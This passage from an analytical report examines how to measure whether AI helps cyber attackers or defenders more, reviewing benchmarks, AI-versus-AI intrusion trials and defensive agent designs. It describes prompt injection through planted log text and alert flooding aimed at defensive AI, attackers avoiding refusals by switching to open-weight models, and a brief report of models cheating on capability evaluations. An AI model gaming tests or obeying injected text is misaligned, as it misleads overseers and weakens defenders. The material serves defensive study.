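| Best score | GPT-5.5, 94.1% of challenges | Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% of points |
| Cost of the best model | $1.16 per solved challenge | $2.98 per 1,000 points |

Defence appears to cost two and a half times as much as attack per 1,000 points, but the contest's organisers decided how many points each question was worth. Opus 4.8 answered about 30 of the 31 questions correctly at a reported total of $28.80, or 96 cents per correct answer, and by that measure defence looks cheaper than attack. Neither 1,000 points nor a correct answer corresponds to a solved puzzle, let alone to a break-in or a prevented break-in.

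The published costs also seem to be about three times too high for a single run, because the total for all three runs is divided by the average result of one. For example, DeepSeek v4 Pro's reported total is $64.58, but with a limit of 75 cents on each of 38 challenges, one run could cost at most about $28.50. This affects the size of the figures more than the comparison between models. The costs cover the models and paid look-ups of internet records, but not the log servers or the analysts who would check the answers.

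Refusals distort the comparison too. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 tries at Cybench and scored zero, so its score doesn't measure its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 tries and solved 9.4% of the challenges, but it had the lowest cost per solve of any model, 42 cents, partly because refusals cost almost nothing. Attackers can avoid refusals by choosing another model, such as DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download. It never refused and solved 86.4% of the challenges.

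A user's level of access can change a model's score as much as the model's ability does. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's Cybench score rose to 87.2%, while its Splunk score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute either change to verification alone, because OpenAI may also have changed its systems between the earlier and later runs.

The size of the budget also matters. Kassianik and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if every try had ended at 80 cents. Spending beyond that point gained Opus 4.8 about 19 percentage points on Cybench but fewer than three on the Splunk questions. They conclude that extra money helps attack more than defence. But GPT-5.5 gained about three points on Cybench and seven on Splunk, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

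Memorised answers probably raise some of the Splunk scores too. Without any tools or logs, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, while Fable 5 earned only 14.6%. When given the answers to earlier questions, Opus 4.8 reached 74.8%. A company investigating a new attack couldn't count on this help, so it might pay considerably more for each correct answer.

The two tests wouldn't give a net balance even with fresh questions and full costs. Cybench has no defender trying to stop the agent, the attacks in the Splunk logs are already over, and nobody did the same tasks without AI for comparison. The results belong in the map as capability shown in a test, with the price as supplementary information.

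### The four conditions

A net balance requires the attacker's result R, in the same unit, under four conditions. Here they are with invented figures for the chance of getting through one stage:

| | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker without AI** | 30% | 20% |
| **Attacker with AI** | 45% | Not yet tested |

Everything except the AI should stay the same across the four cells, including the attackers' skill, the systems they attack, their time limit and the definition of success. If the 45% came from attacks on small firms and the 20% from a test at a bank, the difference would partly reflect the targets.

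Attacker uplift is 15 percentage points, from 30% to 45%. The defender's AI alone cuts the attacker's chance of success by 10 points. The net balance is the difference between the attacker's chance when both sides use AI and the 30% baseline. Nobody has tested that combination (the empty cell), so subtracting 10 from 15 doesn't establish a balance of 5 points in the attacker's favour.

The other three cells limit the missing figure if we assume that AI never makes the side using it worse off. The chance is 20% when only the defender has AI, and giving AI to the attacker as well can't lower it. It is 45% when only the attacker has AI, and giving AI to the defender as well can't raise it. The missing figure therefore lies between 20% and 45%, which puts the balance between −10 and +15 points, where a negative balance favours the defender.

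These limits always include zero, because the baseline can't be below the defender-only figure or above the attacker-only one. Even precise separate tests can't show which side gains overall without a further assumption. The only exception is when one side's AI makes no difference in its own test, which at least rules out a gain for that side.

The assumption that AI never hurts its user could also be wrong. Analysts sometimes accept an AI's wrong verdict, and the simulated experts expected AI to mislead attackers or slow them down in some of Murray and colleagues' scenarios.

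### Filling the missing cell

One common assumption is that the two effects multiply on the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the three known chances into odds: 0.43 for neither side, 0.82 for the attacker alone and 0.25 for the defender alone.
2. Divide by the baseline to get each side's effect. The attacker's AI multiplies the odds by 1.91 (0.82 ÷ 0.43), and the defender's by 0.58 (0.25 ÷ 0.43).
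3. Apply both effects to the baseline: 0.43 × 1.91 × 0.58 = 0.48.
4. Convert back into a chance: 0.48 ÷ 1.48 = 32%.

The net balance is then about 2 points in the attacker's favour. Other rules give other answers from the same three cells:

| Assumption | Chance when both have AI | Net balance |
|---|---|---|
| The changes in percentage points add up | 35% | +5 |
| The effects multiply on the odds | 32% | +2 |
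| The effects multiply on the chance itself | 30% | 0 |

Working with odds always keeps the result between 0% and 100%, while adding percentage points can push it past 100%. For example, if AI raised the attacker's chance of success at one stage from 60% to 95% and the defender's AI had no effect, a second attacker tool that added the same 35 points would bring the total to 130%. This advantage of using odds isn't evidence that real attacks follow the rule.

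Suppose someone tests both sides' AI together and the attacker succeeds 40% of the time. The balance is then 10 points in the attacker's favour instead of 2. The gap between 32% and 40% is an interaction, meaning that one side's AI has a different effect when the other side has AI too. In this example, the defender's AI lowers the attacker's chance of success by 8 points less when the attacker has AI. The separate tests couldn't have revealed this because neither included both sides' AI.

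Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such a gap. In this mathematical model of an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI, the odds of a breach are:

Odds = baseline odds × attacker's AI effect ÷ (1 + defender's AI effect)

If the defender's effect is the same whatever the attacker does, the two sides' effects on the odds can be multiplied, which gives the 32%. But Bono assumes that attackers aim their AI at the defences they meet. They work on evasion if the defender is good at detection, and flood the queue with alerts if the defender is good at triage. The defender's effect therefore shrinks as the attacker's AI improves.

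In the example, the attacker's AI would have to shrink the defender's effect by about two-thirds. Against an ordinary attacker, the defender's effect in the formula is 0.71, since dividing the odds of 0.43 by 1.71 gives 0.25. In the joint test it is only 0.23, since dividing the odds of 0.82 by 1.23 gives 0.67, or a 40% chance.

Bono assumes this erosion rather than measuring it, so the formula can't replace a joint test. An interaction could also favour the defender. For example, if attackers' AI tended to run the same commands in every intrusion, a defender's AI might detect it more easily than it would detect a human intruder.

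### When the sign is unknown

Real estimates come with ranges, and these often leave it unclear whether the net balance favors the attacker or the defender. The next table keeps the invented baseline at exactly 30% and multiplies together the two sides' effects on the odds. Each combined range runs from the combination most favorable to the defender to the one most favorable to the attacker.

| Estimates | Only attacker has AI | Only defender has AI | Both have AI | Net balance |
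|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ranges | 38–52% | 15–25% | 20–46% | −10 to +16 |
| Narrow ranges | 43–47% | 19–21% | 29–35% | −1 to +5 |
| Larger attacker uplift | 55–65% | 19–21% | 40–54% | +10 to +24 |

The second row is far more precise than any published estimate of attacker uplift, but it still doesn't show who gains, because the two effects nearly cancel out and small errors matter. With attacker-only success at 45%, the balance changes sign when the defender-only figure crosses about 18%. To say who gains, an analyst who estimated 20% would have to be confident that the true value was above that threshold.

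If there is no interaction, the third row favours the attacker across its whole range. The sign could change if the defender's AI worked much better against attackers who use AI. At the lower end of the range, this interaction would have to cut the odds by more than a third, which is a much stronger claim than the second row would require.

A joint test avoids assuming how the two sides' AI interacts, but it adds sampling error. If attackers succeed in 30 of 100 attempts when neither side has AI and in 40 of 100 when both do, the 95% confidence interval for the balance runs from about −3 to +23 points. Researchers would need around 350 attempts under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. They would need about 1,350 attempts in each of the four conditions to confirm that 40% really differs from the 32% predicted by the odds, because the uncertainty in all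 four adds up.

When the sign is unknown, an analyst can still report some useful things:

- **Bounds.** "Between 10 points in the defender's favour and 16 in the attacker's" rules out a collapse of the defence at this stage, provided the stated assumptions hold.
- **A ranking.** If one stage has a balance of +5 to +12 and another −6 to +3, the first has moved further towards attackers, even though the second could favour either side. Overlapping ranges don't support a ranking.
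- **A break-even point.** A company can learn that its AI tool has to bring the chance of success below 18% to offset the attacker's AI, and then test the tool against that target.
- **"Unknown".** This is the right entry when a cell is missing and nobody can justify an assumption to fill it.

A midpoint is less useful than any of these. The midpoint of the wide range in the table is +3, but a manager who saw only that number would think attackers had a small lead.

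The balances for separate stages don't add up to a balance for the whole intrusion, because attackers reach later stages only after passing earlier ones. If defenders' AI stops the least skilled attackers at Initial Access, those who reach Lateral Movement will be more skilled on average, and their success rate there could rise even if AI helped nobody at that stage. Measuring the balance for the whole intrusion would require following the same attempts from start to finish.

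### Which attacker and which defender

Some researchers argue that it makes little sense to ask whether cyberspace in general favours attack or defence. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, defines the balance by comparing what the attacker gains from an operation, minus its cost, with what the defender gains from defending, minus the cost of defence. These amounts depend on who is involved, what they want and how well they are organised.

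Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers spent much of their money on intelligence about how Iran ran the centrifuges, which engineers mostly know from experience and don't keep on computers. An AI that wrote exploits faster would have saved little of that money. In a theft of customer records, where the attacker needs no such knowledge, the same AI could save a large share of the cost.

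Cost alone wouldn't have predicted the attack, because both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than they spent. An attacker may accept an unfavourable balance in dollars if the target is valuable enough.

Organisation matters because, in Slayton's view, most failures of cyber defence have been failures of management. Two hospitals could buy the same AI scanner, but only one might install the recommended patches. In Bono's model, the same AI protects each system less when a defender has to spread its effort over many, unless a warning from one system helps to catch attacks on the others. A figure measured at a firm that shares warnings well between its systems could therefore be much too high for a firm that doesn't.

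Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI after reviewing dozens of arguments about cyber conflict. A single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, because people use "balance" to refer to spending, damage, the power to coerce other countries, and even inconvenience. Attackers range from states to bored teenagers, and targets from governments to small firms. Cost estimates for an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million.

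Lohn (2025) considers what would happen if AI made all cyber activity much cheaper in the policy brief *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Defenders currently spend more than attackers, so they would save more. But attackers could use their savings to launch more attacks, which might lead to more stolen data but fewer or shorter failures of critical systems. Each step changes which side seems to benefit, even though the technology is the same.

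These arguments are strong objections to a single verdict on AI, but much weaker ones to a net balance for one stage. Choosing a stage and a unit settles several of Lohn's questions. Lohn also thinks it is useful to ask how AI will shift the balance, even if nobody can agree on where it stood before, and a net balance measures that shift. Slayton accepts that people can discuss the balance for specific operations with specific goals and adversaries.

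An entry can meet this objection by naming the attacker, the defender and the setting. For example, it might cover a ten-person ransomware gang that has stolen one employee's password at a 200-bed hospital with two security analysts. The gang succeeds if it reaches the patient records within 24 hours. The entry would also name the AI models, the budgets and the month. Murray and colleagues show that this is practical, at least on the attacker's side, because each of their scenarios specifies a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Their results also support Slayton's point, since AI greatly increased the estimated number of successful attacks by ransomware gangs on small firms but only modestly increased the number on large ones.

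A balance this specific may not apply to anyone else. That matters little to the hospital, but it is a serious problem for an AI developer deciding whether to release a model that thousands of different attackers and defenders will use. The developer would need a balance for many attacker-defender pairs and a weight for each. Suppose the balance is +8 points for attacks on small firms and −4 for attacks on large ones. The average is +2 if half of all attempts target small firms, and +6.8 if 90% do.

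AI can change those weights. Bono argues that when one organisation strengthens its defences, some attackers move to another. Better AI at large firms could therefore push attackers towards small ones and raise the average from +2 to +7, even if the balance for each kind of firm stayed the same.

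## Testing the balance with both sides present

A few recent trials include both an attacker and a defender, but none appears to cover all four conditions that a net balance requires. The results of any such trial also apply only to the networks tested. An estimate for a whole sector must account for how many organisations use the defence and how attackers react to it.

### A perfect attack score without defenders

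On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The paper reports that these two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no deliberately planted way in.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

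Earlier in 2026, AISI noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model attacking them could therefore trigger any number of alerts and continue for as long as necessary.

Suppose defenders had a 10% chance of finding and removing the attacker in each hour. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would then survive about 20% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. Both models scored perfectly without defenders, but the faster one could be far more dangerous when defenders are present. Even a 20% chance might satisfy a criminal with many targets, because five tries would cost at most about $840. The 10% figure is invented, and a model that had to avoid alarms might work more quietly or more slowly.

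Other features of the test affect the score. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations and has shown that raising the limit on computing power changes the measured capability. The Zero Energy result is strong evidence of what these models can do to a hardened network that nobody is monitoring. It belongs in the map as capability in a test, but it doesn't show how an attacker would fare against a defended company.

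Smaller additions to a test can also lower attack scores. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on known flaws in web software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 59% of the challenges that involved one vulnerable machine. It scored 37% on networks of several machines, some of them harmless, and 13% when it had to go through one machine to reach the next. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of three up-to-date web firewalls, but their results table shows three models beating one of the firewalls. The models are about a year old, so the drop in scores is more informative than the scores.

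Tests with only a defender have a similar weakness, because the intruder in a recorded attack can't hide, hurry or try something else after being noticed.

AISI doesn't appear to have published a network test with live defenders. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC, notes that tests in synthetic environments provide only limited understanding. Partly for that reason, the British government is trying frontier models in its own cyber defence. Such a trial has real defenders, but it can't measure the attacker's success rate unless someone also attacks the systems under controlled conditions.

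### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published trial to the missing condition. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient attacker, often a state hacking group. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks while imitating one of five such groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller model that specialises in security. The trial covered each combination of network, group and defender once, for a total of 20 runs.

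The defending AI had a 30-minute head start, in which it could change passwords and tighten firewall rules. It then watched for alerts and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. Each run lasted about six hours.

The attacker compromised the company network in all ten runs, taking over between two and 12 machines. On the military network, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This pattern held regardless of which model was defending or which group the attacker was imitating.

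The ten results on the military network may not be due to the AI defender. In earlier work by the same research group, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military network of this kind completely, compared with four hours for a company network, so an undefended military network might also have held out for six hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer runs would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had nothing new to try and were repeating the same scans. That may be true, but only undefended runs of the same length would show how much the defender contributed.

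On the company network, the score may instead understate the defender's effect. The attacker succeeded in all ten runs, but the defender may have limited the damage in the runs where the attacker took only two machines. Comparing the number of machines lost with and without the defender would measure its effect better than recording a win or loss.

The group's earlier work did include undefended runs. Adding an AI defender cut the attackers' success rates by between 0% and 55%. This is one of the few figures that measure how much a defender's AI reduces the success of an attacker's AI. It probably overstates the gain for most companies, since the baseline had no defender at all. The runs also left out attackers without AI, so they can't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

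### PocketAgents: an AI defender against a scripted attack

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, tested whether an AI can stop an attack in progress without a person approving each step. They used a simulated small company network and an attack modelled on DarkSide, the ransomware used against the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. The attack scans the network, spreads to other machines, contacts the attacker's server and copies files out of the network.

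Each run had one defensive agent. One type looked for command and control, and the other for exfiltration (the theft of data). A run went through these steps:

1. A sensor raised an alert and started the agent.
2. The agent searched the network's records, within a limit on the number of queries.
3. It submitted a report with fixed fields, including whether it had confirmed an attack and which address to block.
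4. Ordinary software checked that the report had the right format and requested an action on an approved list.
5. If the report passed, the software blocked the connection.

Three models each ran both agents three times, for a total of 18 runs:

| Model | Attack contained | Report failed the format check | Agent chose no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 | 1 | 0 |
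| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 6 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 13 of 18 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 contained runs, the attacker infected one machine and stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its first instructions, not counting the time the sensor took to detect the attack.

The four format failures differ from failures to recognise an attack. In three, GPT-4o mini wrote an analysis in ordinary prose but never submitted the required report. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku submitted eight interim reports but omitted the final one. Better instructions might fix these failures, but an agent that examines the evidence and decides that nothing is wrong needs a different remedy.

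These results are unusually easy to place on a stage-by-stage map because each agent corresponds to an ATT&CK tactic. The command-and-control agent contained eight of nine attacks, and the exfiltration agent contained five of nine. GPT-5.2 contained all three attacks with either agent, so the gap may reflect the weaker models' trouble with the report format more than a difference between the stages.

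The main limitation is that the 18 runs repeat one attack, with the attacker's server at the same fixed address. The runs measure how consistently the agents handle that attack and show little about how the agents would handle others. A fixed rule blocking the server's address and port would probably have contained all 18. Barbieri and colleagues say that the counts don't support confidence intervals.

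The trial also had no runs without an attack. An agent that blocked the suspicious connection after every alert could have scored 18 out of 18 and still been unusable, because it would have cut off backups and software updates. The network carried some harmless monitoring traffic, and the agents blocked only the attacker's connection, but that isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The attacker followed a script, so the 13 containments belong under "defender with AI, attacker without", not in the cell for AI on both sides.

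Barbieri and colleagues planned 36 runs, but half never reached the agent because the model providers rejected the requests. Some requests used model names that no longer worked, and others used a setting that the model didn't accept. Leaving these runs out of a comparison between agents was reasonable, but an estimate for real use should include such failures, because a company whose defence stopped working when a provider retired a model would have no protection.

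### Agents that practise on each other

Liu and colleagues instead pair attacking and defending agents to find and fix weaknesses before a real attack. A red agent attacks a web application and reports the faulty file, the cause of the problem and the input that exploited it. A blue agent uses the report to write a patch, restarts the application and checks that it still works. The red agent then attacks the patched version.

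After three rounds, the blue agent had defended 80% of the test cases, and after five rounds 90%. Liu and colleagues compared this with a group of agents that cooperated instead of attacking each other. The cooperating agents did better at first, but their patches broke the application in up to 60% of cases. The red and blue agents' patches never broke it, and their process used about 18% less text from the models.

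A defence counted as successful only if the attack failed and the application still worked. Any measure of the net balance should use the same rule, because otherwise switching off an online shop would count as a successful defence against hacking.

Criminals don't send the defender a detailed report after each break-in, as the red agent did, so the 90% doesn't predict how well the application would withstand them. The blue agent also learned from the same attacker that later tested it, so a different attacker might find flaws that the red agent missed. The result fits best under D3FEND's Source Code Hardening, as evidence that hostile testing produces better patches than cooperation between agents, though the experiment had no baseline without AI.

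### Organisations that adopt defences late

A defence that works in a trial protects only the organisations that use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that the debate about attack and defence overlooks "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old software, too few security staff and slow procedures. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

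Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many of these organisations are easy to break into, but skilled attackers are scarce and prefer targets that pay well. Most weak organisations have therefore escaped serious attacks.
2. AI can do much of the attacker's work, so attacks on less profitable targets become worthwhile. People with less skill can also launch attacks, and investigators find it harder to trace them.
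3. AI shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and a working attack, so it won't be enough to catch up with the standards of today's best defenders.
4. Organisations tend to spend more on security only after a successful attack, so the improvement comes too late for many of them.

Murphy and Stone conclude that the important question for these organisations is how much extra risk AI brings, and that it is of little use for them to ask whether AI favours attackers or defenders in general. Size doesn't separate the two groups. The credit agency Equifax had a security department and regular audits, but it hadn't acted on the recommendations of an audit that identified eight problems with its patching years before the 2017 theft of about 148 million people's records.

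Evidence from 2026 supports much of this. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that AI has reduced the margin for error for organisations that neglect the basics. NCSC's *Cyber chief* similarly blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

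The tracing argument also has some experimental support. In Balassone and colleagues' runs on the company network, 55–80% of the techniques the AI used were ones ATT&CK lists for the group it was imitating. An ordinary criminal with a similar agent might therefore be mistaken for a state hacking group.

The third step is less certain. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November, software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC's later warning about AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily contradict this, because those attacks used familiar weaknesses.

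Murphy and Stone's division between leading and trailing organisations may also be too simple. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that also applies to well-run organisations. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI often gets no such signal, and its mistakes can shut down the systems it is meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon thinks autonomous defence cannot yet be relied on, so even the best defenders may be slow to adopt it.

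Delay hurts defenders because attackers eventually get similar models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. AISI put that gap at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A hospital that takes a year to choose, test and install a tool based on a new closed model would start using it at least five months after attackers could download something comparable.

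No survey appears to measure how many organisations use AI defences at each stage of an attack. The NCSC's statements contain expert judgements and observations but no adoption rates. Anyone who scales up a trial result therefore has to assume an adoption rate, and should state that assumption.

### Scaling a gain from one organisation to a sector

Suppose a sector has 1,000 similar organisations, which together suffer 1,000 successful attacks a year. An AI tool cuts successful attacks on its users by 40%, and a quarter of the organisations adopt it. Without it, they would have suffered 250 of the attacks. The tool prevents 100 of those, so successful attacks across the sector fall by 10%.

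The reduction is smaller if attackers who fail against the tool's users succeed elsewhere:

| Case | Attacks on users | Attacks on others | Total | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts the tool | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | |
| Attackers don't move | 150 | 750 | 900 | 10% |
| Half of the prevented attacks succeed elsewhere | 150 | 800 | 950 | 5% |
| All of them succeed elsewhere | 150 | 850 | 1,000 | 0% |

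In general:

Overall reduction = reduction among users × users' share of successful attacks × share of prevented attacks that don't succeed elsewhere

A study that compared users with non-users could badly misjudge the tool's overall effect. If attackers don't move, users suffer 40% fewer successful attacks than similar organisations without the tool. In the last row, the tool has prevented nothing overall but looks more effective, with users suffering 47% fewer attacks than the other organisations because those organisations are now worse off.

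The second term in the formula is the users' share of attacks, which may differ from their share of organisations because early buyers of security tools often have good defences already. If the 250 users would have suffered only 100 of the 1,000 successful attacks, the tool would prevent 40 of them, a 4% reduction in the total even if no attackers moved.

An increase in attempts can also outweigh a real gain. If AI increased the number of attempts by half across the sector, the 900 successful attacks in the second row would become 1,350. A net balance based on the chance of success per attempt would show an improvement even as the number of victims rose. Since Murphy and Stone expect AI to increase the number of attacks, the number of attempts should appear next to any such balance.

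Some effects work in the other direction. Organisations that share warnings can protect others that don't have the tool, and some attackers may give up if enough targets become unprofitable. A trial at one company won't show any of these effects.

### When attackers change route

Attackers can also stay with the same target and try another way in. Suppose that of 100 successful intrusions, 60 begin with phishing and 40 with stolen passwords. A new email tool stops half of the phishing attacks, which leaves 70 intrusions. If 20 of the 30 blocked attackers then get in with stolen passwords, the total rises to 90.

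The email tool's 50% gain against phishing is correct, but intrusions through Initial Access fall by only 10%. A balance for that stage should count attackers' successes by any route. It also requires a test in which attackers can choose their route and try again after a failure. Defenders can respond by strengthening the next-easiest route before spending more on the one they have just closed.

A defensive tool can also give attackers a way to control machines. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, Balassone and colleagues' attackers took over Velociraptor, which the defenders used to monitor and manage their computers, and used it to control machines they had compromised. The profiles of the hacking groups contained no instruction to do this. A map that credited the tool under Detect, without recording its misuse under Command and Control, would overstate its benefit.

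Organisations can reduce this risk by limiting who can send commands through such tools, giving those accounts extra protection and monitoring their use. More generally, tests should let attackers target the defensive software as well as the systems it protects.

### Attacks on the defensive AI

A defensive AI bases its decisions on evidence that the attacker can partly control. An intruder might give a program a misleading name, insert log text that the model mistakes for an instruction, or set off many false alerts to hide a real one. The AI could then overlook the attack or block something the company needs.

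PocketAgents limits the second kind of harm. Barbieri and colleagues treat the model as untrusted, so it can only request actions on the approved list. A deceived agent might still ask to block the wrong address, but it couldn't delete accounts or shut down servers. They also propose checking that the address appears in the records the agent has seen. They did this only after the runs, and a clever attacker could still put a legitimate address in those records.

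None of this helps if the attacker persuades the agent that nothing is wrong, because "no action" is a valid report. Defenders therefore need another way to notice the attack, such as fixed detection rules that don't depend on the same model. They can also remove suspicious text from the evidence before the model reads it, and keep essential servers off the list of things the model may block. Barbieri and colleagues didn't test any attacks of this kind, so the 13 containments don't show how well the design resists them.

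Human approval is another safeguard, but it takes time. In the runs where GPT-4o mini failed to stop data theft, the entire run, including the full compromise, averaged about 224 seconds. A person who needed five minutes to approve a block would have been too late. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports. The NCSC suggests judging whether to automate an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, a company might let AI disconnect one laptop for ten minutes but require a person to approve cutting off a payment system.

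A joint test should include some attackers who know about the defensive AI and try to mislead it. If the defence stops 60% of ordinary attacks and 35% of attacks that target the AI, the map should include both figures.

### A checklist for published maps

Readers can spot most of the common faults in a map without repeating any of the tests.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The balance comes from one-sided tests | Every cited test has an attacker or a defender, but never both |
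| The baseline is missing or too weak | A final score has no comparison, or the comparison is with no defence at all |
| A capability counts as a gain | The "gain" is a benchmark score or a number of flaws found |
| Ratings stand in for measurements | The map includes sums, differences or averages of levels such as "high" and "medium" |
| The same gain counts more than once | One study supports several rows, and the total includes all of them |
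| Unknown values count as zero | A cell contains a zero but no source |
| The costs of the defence are missing | There are no figures for false alarms, refusals or outages |
| The attacker can't adapt | Every run repeats one script, or the attacker has only one route |
| Everyone supposedly uses the defence | A result from one organisation describes a whole sector, with no adoption rate |
| The two sides don't match | The AI models, dates, targets or ATT&CK versions differ, or the map omits them |
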